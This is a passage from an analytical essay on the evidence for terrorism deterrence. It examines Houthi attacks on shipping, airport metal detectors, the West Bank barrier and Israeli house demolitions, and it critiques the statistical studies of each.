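The patrols also depended on intelligence, because a city can't keep police cars at every landmark day and night. The warning that prompted them came partly from a captured al-Qaeda operative, so if Faris was deterred, that capture helped to deter him.

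The alleged plot to release cyanide gas in the New York subway is harder to judge. The journalist Ron Suskind made the allegation public in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, relying on reports from an informant close to al-Qaeda. In his account, the attackers were about 45 days from releasing the gas when Ayman al-Zawahiri called them off in early 2003. If so, disruption is excluded because nobody had arrested them, and incapacity is unlikely because they were so close to acting. The remaining explanation is that Zawahiri reportedly wanted something bigger.

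But no bigger attack followed. A later plan may have failed, or the informant may have been wrong. Zawahiri may also have lost his nerve and told his men he was saving them for a bigger operation as an excuse. If he meant it, his ambition would help explain the lack of attacks. When a group refuses to follow 11 September with anything smaller, few of its members can carry out the attacks it wants. A change of strategy can therefore leave a group short of capable attackers, even if its members are as skilled as before.

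The American record as a whole rules out a general loss of interest in attacking. It also rules out fear of retaliation as the main restraint on al-Qaeda's leaders, and guards as the reason unguarded places were mostly left alone. Al-Qaeda's losses, a small supply of capable people inside the country and better police work all remain possible explanations. Deterrence by denial is a good explanation for the absence of hijackings and a possible one for Faris. Nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much each factor contributed, and luck may also have played a part.

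### Houthi attacks on shipping

The United States lists both al-Qaeda and the Houthis as terrorist organisations, but in theory the Houthis should be easier to deter. They have a capital, ports and an airport, and so the "return address" that al-Qaeda lacked. According to the Council on Foreign Relations guide *Conflict in Yemen and the Red Sea* (2026), they vowed early on to continue their attacks until there was a ceasefire in Gaza and aid could enter. Outsiders can therefore check whether the attacks stopped when those conditions were met.

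The Joint Maritime Information Center, which shares warnings with merchant crews, publishes a monthly count of reported Houthi activity against merchant ships, including near misses (JMIC 2026). The count ends in January 2026, so the last two rows of this timeline are based on other reports.

| Period | Main events | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov to Dec 2023 | The Houthis hijack the *Galaxy Leader* and start attacking ships | 22 |
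| Jan to Aug 2024 | The United States and Britain bomb Houthi targets from 12 January | 76 |
| Sept to Nov 2024 | The bombing continues | 13 |
| Dec 2024 to Feb 2025 | A ceasefire begins in Gaza on 19 January | 2 |
| Mar to Apr 2025 | The United States begins Operation Rough Rider on 15 March | 1 |
| May to June 2025 | The Houthis and Washington agree a truce on 6 May | 0 |
| July to Sept 2025 | The Houthis sink two ships in July | 5 |
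| Oct 2025 to Jan 2026 | A new ceasefire begins in Gaza in October | 0 |
| Feb to June 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran on 28 February | None by late March |
| July to Nov 2026 | The Houthis declare an embargo on Saudi shipping on 20 July | Attacks resume; no comparable count |

#### Bombing and attacks in 2024

American and British bombing did not stop the attacks. JMIC lists 24 incidents in the 54 days before the first strikes, about 13 a month, and 57 from then to the end of June, or 10 a month. But there were also fewer ships to attack. Traffic dropped suddenly after a committee of London insurers widened its high-risk area on 18 December 2023, according to ACLED's *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025). It soon fell below half its normal level, so each ship that still came through was probably in more danger than before the bombing.

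The timing within the year also fits poorly with deterrence. ACLED, a non-profit that collects data on political violence, reports that the United States sharply escalated its strikes in late May after a five-week pause. JMIC counts four incidents in May, fewer than in any other full month up to then, and 17 in June. Yemen's internationally recognised government had also just moved to weaken the Houthis' hold on the financial sector. We can't tell from the record which of the two pressures provoked the surge, but neither reduced attacks in the short run.

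The Houthis' declared aims don't explain these ups and downs either, since the war in Gaza went on all year.

#### The pause of December 2024

Incidents fell to between three and five a month in the autumn and to one in December, before either of the events that people most often credit with ending the attacks. The Gaza ceasefire was still weeks away, and Rough Rider, Donald Trump's much heavier bombing campaign, began only in March. ACLED finds that the Houthis were attacking Israel almost daily in December and January, which suggests that they were not winding down in expectation of a ceasefire.

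Those attacks also rule out a general shortage of missiles and drones. ACLED suggests that strikes and months of fighting had probably reduced the arsenal, and that the Houthis were saving what remained because they knew an occasional hit would be enough to keep shipping companies nervous. ACLED also gives weight to Saudi diplomacy. In July 2024 the Saudis brokered a deal that lifted the financial restrictions, and the Houthis were hoping for a wider peace agreement.

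JMIC's list partly supports the diplomatic explanation. It shows no incidents for two weeks after 20 July, but then ten in August, more than in July. A security expert told ACLED that Houthi hardliners had attacked one of the August targets, the tanker *Sounion*, to disrupt the Saudi talks. Even without that attack, there were nine incidents in August, so the talks can't have restrained the Houthis much at that stage, though they may have done so by December.

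The bombing may also have contributed, but it had gone on for most of the year before attacks fell away. This delay fits a gradual loss of weapons better than fear, because the Houthis had known since January what the strikes were like. In December, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS 2024) forecast that the strikes were unlikely to weaken the Houthis enough to stop the attacks, but that a Gaza ceasefire might stop them. The attacks on ships had nearly stopped before anyone could test either forecast.

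#### Rough Rider and the truce with Washington

When Rough Rider began on 15 March 2025, the Houthis had attacked almost no merchant ships for three months. But four days earlier they had announced a new ban on Israeli ships, and *What the End of the Houthi Campaign Means for U.S. Power* (Knights, 2025) gives their threat to Israeli shipping as the reason for the campaign. ACLED estimates that Rough Rider killed 515 people in 51 days, compared with 35 in just over a year of earlier American and British strikes. The Media Line's opinion piece *Red Sea Calm Follows Trump-Ordered Assault on Houthi Strongholds* credits Rough Rider with the calm that followed.

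The claim is worth considering, even though the calm had started before the campaign. Israel resumed its war in Gaza that March, but the Houthis did not enforce their new ban on Israeli ships or the ban they declared in May on shipping to and from Haifa. Given their stated aims, they should have been attacking ships that spring.

Fear of more bombing would explain why the Houthis held back. So would the heavy casualties in their missile and drone units reported by a Yemeni analyst whom the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) cites. Alternatively, the bans may have been mostly talk. The Houthis had announced five phases of escalation by July 2024, and ACLED judges the last two largely rhetorical.

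The truce of 6 May is a better case for deterrence. Oman, which brokered it, announced that neither side would target the other, including American vessels in the Red Sea. American bombing would stop if attacks on Americans stopped, which is the kind of conditional offer that Trager and Zagorcheva say a deterrer must make. ACLED reports that attacks on American ships did stop. This is the only halt since 2023 that directly followed heavy bombing.

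Trump said the Houthis had "capitulated", while their leader denied any surrender. Each side claimed that the other had backed down, according to the Sana'a Center's *US Leaves Yemen Worse Than It Found It*. Both may have been partly right. ACLED cites an estimate that the campaign cost about $1 billion in its first two weeks, so Washington had its own reasons to stop. Iran may also have helped bring about the truce. JINSA, an American think tank that favours close ties with Israel, points to a New York Times report in which two Iranian officials said that Tehran had persuaded the Houthis to leave American forces alone while it negotiated over its nuclear programme.

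The truce did not protect other countries' ships. In *Depleted but still potent*, a Reuters feature published by Baird Maritime, the chief Houthi negotiator said the truce did not extend to Israel, and he did not rule out attacks on ships linked to Israel. On 6 and 8 July the Houthis attacked the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, and both sank. AP's *What to know as Yemen’s Houthi rebels launch new, more violent attacks* called the campaign more violent, and JMIC counts four deaths that month.

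These sinkings came two months after the heaviest American bombing ended, so Rough Rider cannot have left the Houthis unable to attack ships or too frightened to attack any. The record is still consistent with a narrower fear of what the United States would do if the Houthis attacked American ships.

#### From the Gaza ceasefire to the war with Iran

At the end of August 2025, the Houthis fired a missile at a tanker, days after an Israeli attack killed their prime minister, according to AFP's *Yemen's Huthis say they targeted Red Sea ship with missile* (2025). More incidents followed in September, but JMIC records none from the start of the Gaza ceasefire in October to the end of January. In November, AP (2025) reported on a letter to Hamas in which the Houthi chief of staff promised to resume attacks if Israel resumed its "aggression against Gaza".

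Schuler (2025) notes in *Houthis Declare Suspension of Red Sea Attacks, But Maritime Threat Remains* that the chief of staff was new to the job because Israeli air strikes had killed his predecessor. The deaths of senior leaders are therefore another possible explanation for the pause. But a new round of attacks had begun just after the prime minister was killed, so it is hard to see why another death should have ended them. The ceasefire, which the Houthis had said they were waiting for, explains the change better.

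In early 2026 the Houthis' declarations became a much worse guide to their actions. JMIC had noted threats in January to attack ships if anyone struck Iran. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February. Morgan reported on the shipping site gCaptain that two senior Houthi officials had said attacks on shipping would resume. Four weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns on Bab El-Mandeb Strait After Iran Shipping Threat* (2026), the US Maritime Administration still knew of no such attacks since the October ceasefire.

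Analysts who spoke to The National (2026) that March gave several explanations for the restraint, any of which would account for the quiet month. Michael Hanna of the International Crisis Group said nobody was sure, but thought it plausible that Iran was keeping Red Sea attacks in reserve. Samir Ragheb, a retired Egyptian brigadier, mentioned the truce with Washington, a possible understanding with Saudi Arabia, the large American fleet in the region and a secessionist threat in southern Yemen. Salma Hassan, a Yemen specialist, thought the Houthis were waiting for the right moment.

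The following months were more informative. The Houthis fired missiles at Israel in late March and then, according to New Lines Magazine, did little until 8 June. MarineLink's *Yemeni Houthis Threaten Israeli Red Sea Shipping* (2026) reported that they announced a ban on Israeli ships that day. On 20 July they began targeting Saudi Arabia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they cited the Saudi blockade of Yemen and a recent attack on Sanaa's airport as their reasons. CFR soon listed four attacks on oil tankers. In August an attack on a small cargo ship killed four of its crew, according to MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026). Yemen's transport ministry blamed the Houthis, who did not claim responsibility.

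An understanding between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia fits this sequence well. The Houthis left shipping alone while relations held, targeted Saudi tankers when relations broke down, and told other ships that they could pass. The theory that Iran was holding the Houthis in reserve fits too, because Saudi Arabia was using the Red Sea to export oil that could no longer leave through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed. Trouble at home fits less well, since a group too busy to attack ships would be unlikely to start a conflict with its richest neighbour.

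Incapacity doesn't explain this case either. In its 8 November update, JMIC (2026) said that the Houthis had "maintained capability" and that it expected further attacks, although it had confirmed none on merchant ships in the southern Red Sea in the previous three days. Fear of the United States may still be one reason the Houthis singled out Saudi ships. But a quarrel with Saudi Arabia would lead them to the same targets, so their choice doesn't show whether fear played a part.

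Saudi force has not produced a pause of its own. After the Houthis struck Riyadh's airport, Saudi forces bombed missile launchers and targets in Sanaa, but CFR's guide records more missiles aimed at Riyadh afterward. On 30 November, The DeepDraft's *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026) reported that the Houthis had ordered ships to leave Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports and claimed a strike on Jeddah, which Riyadh had not confirmed.

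## Do security barriers deter attacks or move them elsewhere?

The Houthi record is hard to interpret because bombing, diplomacy and wars elsewhere kept overlapping. A security barrier should be easier to judge because it goes up in a known place at a known time. It is also the clearest attempt at deterrence by denial. But a barrier can block attackers without deterring them, and it may leave the next town more exposed.

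### How little anyone has tested

The seven useful studies that van Um and Pisoiu contrasted with 20,000 others come from *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews evidence on social policy. Only 354 of the 20,000 even hinted at an evaluation, and the reviewers obtained 80 that seemed to contain one. Many of these only described a programme, asked people how they felt about it or asserted that it worked. Only 21 tested a measure against an outcome, and ten of those did so with moderate rigour, for example by using a comparison group or a series of counts from before and after the measure. The reviewers excluded three of the ten because they were medical, such as studies of smallpox vaccination.

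The evidence is less varied than it would be from seven independent studies. An overlapping group of economists wrote four of them, and five relied mainly on versions of one chronology of terrorist incidents, so any gap in that chronology affects most of the evidence.

Van Um and Pisoiu called the larger body of work available by 2015 an "illusion of knowledge", partly because researchers judged the same measure by different standards. They distinguished a policy's output, its outcome and its impact. For a border fence, these might be the kilometres built, the fall in illegal crossings and the fall in attacks. A government can truthfully report success on the first two while attacks continue. They found no systematic evidence on surveillance cameras, which many countries have installed to deter terrorists.

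*Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, which reviews work from 2006 to 2016, is more encouraging. It finds much support for situational prevention, but also obstacles in data and method. Situational prevention means making an offence harder or riskier instead of trying to change the offender. Other recent reviews mostly cover different measures. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023) mapped research on criminal justice in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*. RUSI's *Summary and recommendations* (2021), on youth work, reintegration and training for governments and police, called the evidence "very limited". *Non-criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural radicalisation amongst children* (2025) still describes knowledge as limited.

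### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airport screening is the barrier that researchers have studied longest. *The Year of the Skyjacker* (Koerner) describes how an American in 1972 could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counts 124 attempts to hijack US airliners from 1968 to 1972. On 5 January 1973 the government made airlines search every passenger and carry-on bag. There was one hijacking that year and ten more from 1974 to 1976.

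Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* declared the campaign a success after five months without a domestic hijacking. Quiet spells this short are rarely strong evidence that something has changed, but this one was, because hijackings had averaged about two a month. At that rate, the chance of five months with none is roughly 1 in 30,000 if hijackings are independent. They weren't quite independent, because successful hijackers inspired imitators, but luck is still a poor explanation.

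A passing fashion is a better one, since hijackings outside the United States also rose steeply in 1968 and fell after 1972. Landes tested this by adding foreign hijackings to his statistical model of American ones. He estimated that halving the worldwide fad in the peak years would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings, whereas raising the chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. He then fitted the model to the years before screening and projected it forward, holding the chance of capture at its 1972 level. Without screening, he concluded, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976, on top of the 11 that took place. (His closing summary gives 67 as the upper figure, but his totals and costs fit 60.)

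Landes's projection assumes that would-be hijackers after 1972 were much like those before, but his own history of hijacking gives some reason to doubt this. Of 18 hijackers who demanded a ransom and a parachute, only the first, known as D. B. Cooper, got away. Landes thought that by the end of 1972 the odds were bad enough to discourage further attempts of this kind. Fewer hijackers were also trying to reach Cuba, as word spread of how Cuba treated them. Screening probably prevented dozens of hijackings, but the number would have fallen somewhat without it.

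#### Looking for the attacks that moved

Landes counted only hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) asked what happened to other kinds of attack. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. If one type of attack takes more resources than before, a rational group will switch to a similar type.

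They used quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, which gave them 20 quarters before the detectors and 64 after. Their method builds on the interrupted time series, which in a simple form looks like this:

y(t) = a + b·y(t − 1) + c·D(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the number of hijackings in a quarter, y(t − 1) is the number in the quarter before, and e(t) is random variation. D(t) is 0 before the detectors are installed and 1 from then on, so c is the immediate change in hijackings. Because the number in each quarter depends partly on the number in the quarter before, the eventual change is larger, c / (1 − b). If c were −3 and b were 0.5, hijackings would fall by 3 in the first quarter and by 6 in the long run. Enders and Sandler combined this with a vector autoregression, a set of such equations in which each type of attack also depends on past numbers of the other types.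 The model can therefore detect a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings.

They found that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations, kidnappings and sieges in which attackers barricade themselves in with hostages. Lum and colleagues pooled their estimates with those from other studies of airport security. The figures are changes in the number of events per period, usually a quarter.

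| Type of event | Pooled change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

Each figure is an average across separate findings, not a total, so the last row doesn't prove that the detectors achieved nothing overall. If kidnappings, assassinations and bombings each rose by 7, the average rise would be 7 and the total rise 21. The categories also overlap, since some findings count bombings and others count any event in which someone died. Lum and colleagues warn that the pooling is only illustrative. The evidence supports the direction of the two changes much better than it supports the claim that they cancel out.

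Whether the detectors caused the rise in other attacks is less certain. Their estimated effect includes any lasting change that began at about the same time, and new groups or new quarrels could also have produced more kidnappings in the 1970s. Most American hijackers wanted a free flight to Havana, so they are unlikely to have turned to assassination when they couldn't get one. If the detectors did lead some hijackers to switch to other attacks, those hijackers were probably members of political groups.

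#### Did the detectors affect terrorists?

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated terrorist hijackings from others. They collected 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 826 for which they had enough detail, all before 1986. They classed 123 of these as terrorist, meaning that the hijackers used fear or force to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal. They measured the number of days from each attempt to the next and estimated how much new policies changed the rate of attempts.

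Dugan and colleagues estimated that after February 1973 the rate of non-terrorist hijackings was 63% lower than it would otherwise have been. For terrorist hijackings they estimated a 47% fall, but there were so few cases that the uncertainty ranged from a 77% fall to a 17% rise. They concluded that the policies had reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones.

Their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The estimated 47% fall in terrorist hijackings narrowly misses statistical significance, but that doesn't show that detectors had no effect, and they acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is itself weak. That difference may reflect geography, with terrorists reacting to detectors much as other hijackers did but encountering fewer of them. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began at American airports, where detectors were introduced first.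 Hijackings that began outside the United States, whatever the motive, fell by an estimated 48%, almost the same as terrorist hijackings.

The estimates also combine the effects of three policies. Within about a month of introducing the detectors, the United States had agreed with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers and had stationed police at every checkpoint.

A more basic difficulty is that the aviation authority's data include only hijackers who got past the security gate. They leave out a man who was foiled when guards found his pistol at the metal detector, and also a man who was deterred and left his pistol at home. Either way, the data show one fewer hijacking, and Dugan and colleagues say they do not separate the two. Tighter screening rules in January 1972 had not reduced hijackings of American flights, and they suggest that passengers noticed the later metal detectors more than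 those rules. That would hint at deterrence, since visibility matters for scaring hijackers off but hardly at all for catching them. But the earlier screening may also have been worse at finding guns.

### How to count attacks that move

Researchers measure displacement by comparing the fall in attacks on the protected target with any rise elsewhere. Suppose a city has 10 attacks a year on embassies and 10 on hotels. The government fortifies the embassies, and the following year there are 4 attacks on embassies and 13 on hotels. Embassy attacks have fallen by 6 and hotel attacks have risen by 3, so half of those 6 attacks have moved to hotels and the city suffers 3 fewer overall. If hotel attacks had risen to 16, all 6 would have moved.

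This arithmetic assumes that attacks on hotels would otherwise have stayed at 10. If a new campaign was pushing up attacks everywhere, the rise at the hotels might have nothing to do with the embassies. Researchers also have to guess where attackers would go. If they count only attacks on hotels, they will miss a shift to restaurants or to a poorer country next door, but they can't distinguish 3 extra bombings from ordinary variation if they count every attack in the world.

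Even if all the attacks moved to hotels, the guards would still have deterred attacks on embassies, since the attackers wanted to attack an embassy, could have tried, and chose not to because of the guards. A rise in hotel attacks strengthens the case for deterrence at the embassies, because people who had lost the will or the means to attack would not be bombing hotels. Claims of success therefore need to specify what the barrier protected. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site reasonably rates airport security "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but that rating does not cover a traveller's risk of being kidnapped after landing.

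Evidence from embassies is mixed. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying them reduced hostage sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. Lum and colleagues pooled the studies of embassy security and found no clear effect.

### The West Bank barrier

Israel began building a barrier along the West Bank in mid-2002, during the Palestinian uprising called the second intifada. Most of it is an electronic fence with ditches and patrol roads, and about 40 km is concrete wall. By the end of 2009, nearly 500 km were in operation. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the barrier using Israel Security Agency records of 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011. Of these, 3,296 took place on the Israeli side.

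Suicide bombings, which the barrier was meant to stop, had almost ended by early 2005, when the barrier was half built. To study attacks of all kinds, Perry and colleagues used a quarterly model with one term for the start of construction and another for the share of the planned barrier in operation. The table shows the estimated changes on the Israeli side, measured in standard deviations of the quarterly attack counts from before the barrier. A change of 0.8 or more counts as large.

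| Attacks on the Israeli side | When building began | Once building had stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Whole barrier | About −1 | Slightly above 0 |
| Without the Jerusalem segment | −1.33 | −1.91 |
| Jerusalem segment only | +0.13 | +3.17 |

Stabbings and firebombings rose around Jerusalem, where many Palestinians live on the Israeli side and can move freely. Neither requires equipment that a checkpoint would find. Deaths on the Israeli side still stayed down overall, because suicide bombings had caused more than half of the deaths in the worst years while making up less than 5% of attacks.

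Perry and colleagues looked for displacement in two places and found little. Attacks did not rise along the southern stretch where Israel had built no barrier, and they also fell on the Palestinian side, except near Jerusalem. Criminologists call a fall in crime beyond the protected area a "diffusion of benefits". Would-be attackers may overestimate the barrier's reach, and Perry and colleagues suggest that the barrier freed security forces to pursue militants on both sides.

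Attacks could also have fallen on both sides of the fence for reasons unrelated to it. They started to drop when construction began, months before any section was working, and Israel had sent its army into the main West Bank cities that same spring. Construction also began at the peak of a wave of attacks, when they were likely to fall anyway. Perry and colleagues reply that no single outside cause would produce such different results in different segments, and that police numbers grew more slowly than the population. Their reply helps to explain the differences between segments, but police numbers don't measure what the army did. The barrier very probably reduced suicide bombings, though the study can't show by how much.

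#### Discouraged or blocked?

The records that Perry and colleagues used show no attack whether a bomber hears about the fence and stays at home, fails to find a way through or is caught at a checkpoint, so the researchers can't distinguish discouraged attackers from blocked ones. They also count patrols, checkpoints and the operations the barrier made easier as part of the barrier, so their estimate combines the effect of a visible wall with that of arrests people can't see. PoliSciData's *Walls Only Work Where States Can Patrol Them* summarises a wider study in which border fortifications sometimes slowed the spread of militancy, mainly where states could patrol them.

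The best evidence comes from some classified intelligence that the agency let Perry and colleagues examine. From 1999 to 2009 the number of specific and immediate threats hardly changed, and the number of vaguer ones rose slightly. They take this as evidence that the attackers had not lost their motivation, which seems right and rules out changed intent as the main explanation for the fall in attacks. But if the barrier had worked mostly by discouraging people, warnings of imminent attacks should have fallen too. Since threats held steady while attacks fell, it seems more likely that people kept plotting but more of their plots failed. This evidence is weak, because better intelligence could have uncovered a larger share of a smaller number of plots.

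In one case, Amjad Abidi, who led Islamic Jihad in Jenin, told Israeli interrogators that the barrier's construction had forced him and a colleague to change targets. If he was telling the truth, the barrier displaced his attacks and may have deterred him from striking his original targets. He had nonetheless been behind a suicide bombing at a restaurant in Haifa.

#### What happened when the checkpoints closed

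Israel sometimes closes the barrier's checkpoints for a few days, which allows a cleaner comparison. But it often closes them because it expects an attack, so a simple count of attacks could make closures appear to cause them. Nanes and Bachus (2021), in *Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict*, avoided this problem by using Israeli holidays. Holiday dates are set in advance, and the government tends to close the checkpoints on those days whether or not it has heard of a plot.

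Closing the checkpoints cut the chance of at least one attack that day by an estimated 10.7 percentage points, based on attacks from 2000 to 2017. But on days when the checkpoints were open, attacks were most likely right after a closure, apparently because some attackers had waited. During closures, a higher share of attacks involved knives, cars and firebombs, and the locations of attacks changed.

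The method depends on holidays affecting attacks almost entirely through the closures. This may not be quite true, because holidays also change how many people are on the buses and how many police are on the streets. A closure of a few days also can't show what a permanent fence does, since attackers can't wait for the fence to be lifted. Still, the delayed attacks are good evidence that closures left attackers with both the will and the means to attack. The delays don't show whether attackers stayed away because they expected to fail or because they had no way through.

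### Why displacement is seldom complete

Attackers presumably start with the target that suits them best, so the alternatives are harder, less rewarding or both. When a barrier blocks their first choice, some attackers will settle for one of these and others will give up. A group that has trained bombers and handlers for one kind of operation can't quickly retrain them as kidnappers.

Research on ordinary crime supports this. Perry and colleagues cite a 2009 review of 102 studies of situational prevention, of which 68 found no evidence of displacement and 39 found a diffusion of benefits. They use suicide in England and Wales to answer the objection that terrorists are more determined than burglars. When suppliers made domestic gas less poisonous, the total number of suicides fell substantially, even though people with very strong motives could have used other methods.

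The analogy is limited because a person in despair has no organisation looking for alternatives on his behalf. Researchers can also miss displacement, especially when they look in only one or two places. Perry and colleagues say that hijackers in the 1970s did not switch to bombing airliners, which is compatible with Enders and Sandler's finding that kidnappings and assassinations increased. Perry and colleagues' own study leaves out attacks from Gaza, so if Hamas had replaced bombers from the West Bank with rockets from Gaza, the study would have recorded only the fall in bombings.

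Security barriers probably displace some terrorist attacks, but it has not been proven that they displace all of them. How much displacement matters depends on the harm the attacks cause as well as their number. Around Jerusalem, firebomb attacks were less deadly than the earlier suicide bombings. In a National Science Foundation (NSF) account of his research, Sandler describes the opposite result. Terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, so the harm to people was greater even though there may have been fewer attacks.

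Displacement also lowers the value of a barrier. Landes estimated that airport screening cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred, in 1974 dollars and excluding passengers' time. If half of those hijackings were replaced by other attacks, the cost of each attack avoided would double.

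## Do arrests, punishments and killings deter anyone?

Metal detectors and fences are attempts at deterrence by denial. Governments also try deterrence by punishment. If this works, attacks should fall after a wave of arrests, a run of long sentences or the killing of a commander, and sometimes they do. But an imprisoned bomber can't carry out attacks, whether or not his arrest deters others, so the fall may have nothing to do with deterrence.

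### Fewer attackers, or more cautious ones?

Suppose a group has 40 active members who each carry out one attack every two years, for a total of 20 attacks a year. The police arrest 10 of them. Even if the other 30 keep attacking at the same rate, attacks should fall by 5 to 15 a year because of incapacitation. If attacks fall to 9 instead, the 30 still free are attacking at three-fifths of their old rate, and the extra fall of 6 could be deterrence.

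Another possible explanation is that the 10 included the group's only bomb-makers, in which case the other 30 may be just as willing to attack but have no bombs. The arrests could also provoke more attacks, an effect called *backlash*, and this could hide any deterrent effect. In practice, analysts can seldom even begin this subtraction, because they don't know how many members the group has.

A better design is to study a punishment that can frighten people without locking anyone up. Longer sentences do this for a while. If a parliament raises the sentence for bomb-making from 10 years to 15, no bomb-maker spends extra time in prison until the eleventh year, so incapacitation can't explain a fall in bombings before then. Analysts can also look at where attacks decline, because an arrest incapacitates only the cell that loses a member, while news of it may deter people several towns away.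 They can also study punishments imposed on someone other than the attacker.

### House demolitions in the second intifada

A suicide bomber who dies in his attack cannot be punished, so during the second intifada Israel threatened the bombers' families instead. Between October 2001 and 2005 its army demolished 628 houses that had been home to suicide bombers or to people it linked to other attacks. Demolishing a house does not capture or kill any attackers, so the policy comes unusually close to testing whether fear alone deters.

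Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, matched these punitive demolitions with the home districts of 150 suicide bombers. They also examined what they call precautionary demolitions, in which the army cleared houses because of their location, such as along Gaza's border with Egypt, without accusing the residents of anything. Human rights groups object that punitive demolition punishes people for a relative's crime, which the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids, while Israeli officials invoke the convention's exception for military operations.

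Their model covers 16 districts over 63 months and, stripped of its control variables, looks like this:

expected bombers = exp(b × houses demolished the month before + district effect + year effect)

The model includes a district effect because violent districts had both more bombers and more demolitions. Without the district and year effects, demolitions appear to go with more bombings, and opponents of the policy have sometimes cited that raw pattern as proof that it backfires. With both effects included, b is −0.061, so each punitive demolition multiplied the expected number of bombers from that district in the next month by exp(−0.061), or about 0.94. An increase of one standard deviation, about two houses a month, cut the expected number by 11.7%.

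The average district produced a bomber about once every seven months, so the 11.7% cut means one fewer bomber in a little under five years. At two extra houses a month, the army would have demolished about 117 more houses in that time. In the most violent districts, the same percentage cut would have been a larger number of bombers.

Precautionary demolitions had the opposite effect. An increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses a month, raised the number of bombers by 48.7%. Per house, the two effects are nearly equal in size, a 6% fall and a 5% rise. This fits Trager and Zagorcheva's argument that deterrence requires sparing those who hold back. A family that might lose its house because it lives near the border does not reduce that risk by stopping a son from becoming a bomber.

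The evidence for this backlash is thin, though. The estimate leaves out Rafah, the town on the Egyptian border where more than half of the precautionary demolitions took place. With Rafah included, it shrinks to about a third and is no longer statistically significant. Benmelech and colleagues also had figures on precautionary demolitions only for 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 suicide bombers. Surveys give some separate support for a backlash. Peace Science Digest's *How Indiscriminate Counterterrorism Can Backfire* summarises a 2023 study in which Freedman and Klor found that Palestinian opinion grew more radical in districts with precautionary demolitions, while punitive demolitions had no clear effect.

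#### A month of fear

The effect of punitive demolitions was strongest in the following month and faded towards zero over the next few months. It was also local, since demolitions in other districts of the same region made no significant difference.

Both findings are a little hard to explain as deterrence. The army applied the policy everywhere, so a young man in Hebron who was considering what an attack would mean for his family could have learned as much from a demolition in Jenin as from one down the road, and he had no reason to forget it a few months later. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that bombers and their commanders may be short-sighted. They also mention the idea that people who walk past a ruined house every day feel too humiliated to act. If so, the demolitions would have reduced attacks without deterring anyone, because people would have held back out of despair rather than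 because of the consequences they expected.

Israeli officials have pointed to cases in which a recruit's relatives contacted the army and helped it try to stop his attack, to save their home. The threat clearly worked on the family, but it may not have frightened the recruit at all. If soldiers then arrested him, they disrupted his plot rather than deterring him.

#### Was it really the arrests?

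Benmelech and colleagues knew that the army often took several measures at once in the days after a bombing, such as demolishing the bomber's house, killing or capturing his associates and putting the town under curfew. When that happened, the month of quiet that followed could simply be the time the group needed to build a new cell.

To check, they dropped every month in which the army had demolished a house in a town in direct retaliation for a recent suicide attack. The army had done this after 20 attacks. Demolitions and Palestinian deaths tended to rise together in those months, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with only 0.02 in the remaining months. Without the dropped months, the estimate changed only slightly, from −0.061 to −0.056, and they concluded that the effect was deterrence and not incapacitation.

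This test is clever but has a large gap. Arrests can shrink a cell as well as killings can, and Benmelech and colleagues had no figures on arrests by district. Fallah (2023), in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, reused their data and added new data on arrests. He notes that 21% of the suspects whose houses the army demolished were still wanted at the time, so soldiers were presumably looking for them when the demolitions took place.

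Fallah also objected to the year effects, which treat all of 2002 as one period. That spring Israel sent its army into the main West Bank cities in Operation Defensive Shield, and suicide attacks began to decline. Demolitions jumped from 7 in June to 54 in December. A model that compares months within 2002 will show that more demolitions went with fewer bombings, even if the soldiers' presence caused the whole decline. Fallah replaced the year effects with a separate effect for every month, which removes the influence of anything that changed across the whole territory at once.

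With these changes, the effect of punitive demolitions shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while arrests did reduce suicide bombings. The study that seemed to isolate deterrence may therefore have measured incapacitation instead.

Fallah concludes that demolition does not deter, which goes slightly further than his method allows. His month effects remove anything that affected every district equally, so he would have missed the effect if a demolition on the evening news had frightened potential bombers to the same degree in all of them. But Benmelech and colleagues had found no sign of an effect that crossed district lines, so the case for any lasting deterrent effect is weak.

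An Israeli military committee judged demolitions ineffective in 2005, and the defence minister halted them. Israel resumed them in 2014. When human rights organisations petitioned the Supreme Court that November, the judges sided with the army, relying partly on an early version of Benmelech and colleagues' paper. Fallah's reanalysis appeared in *Defence and Peace Economics* ten years later.

### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

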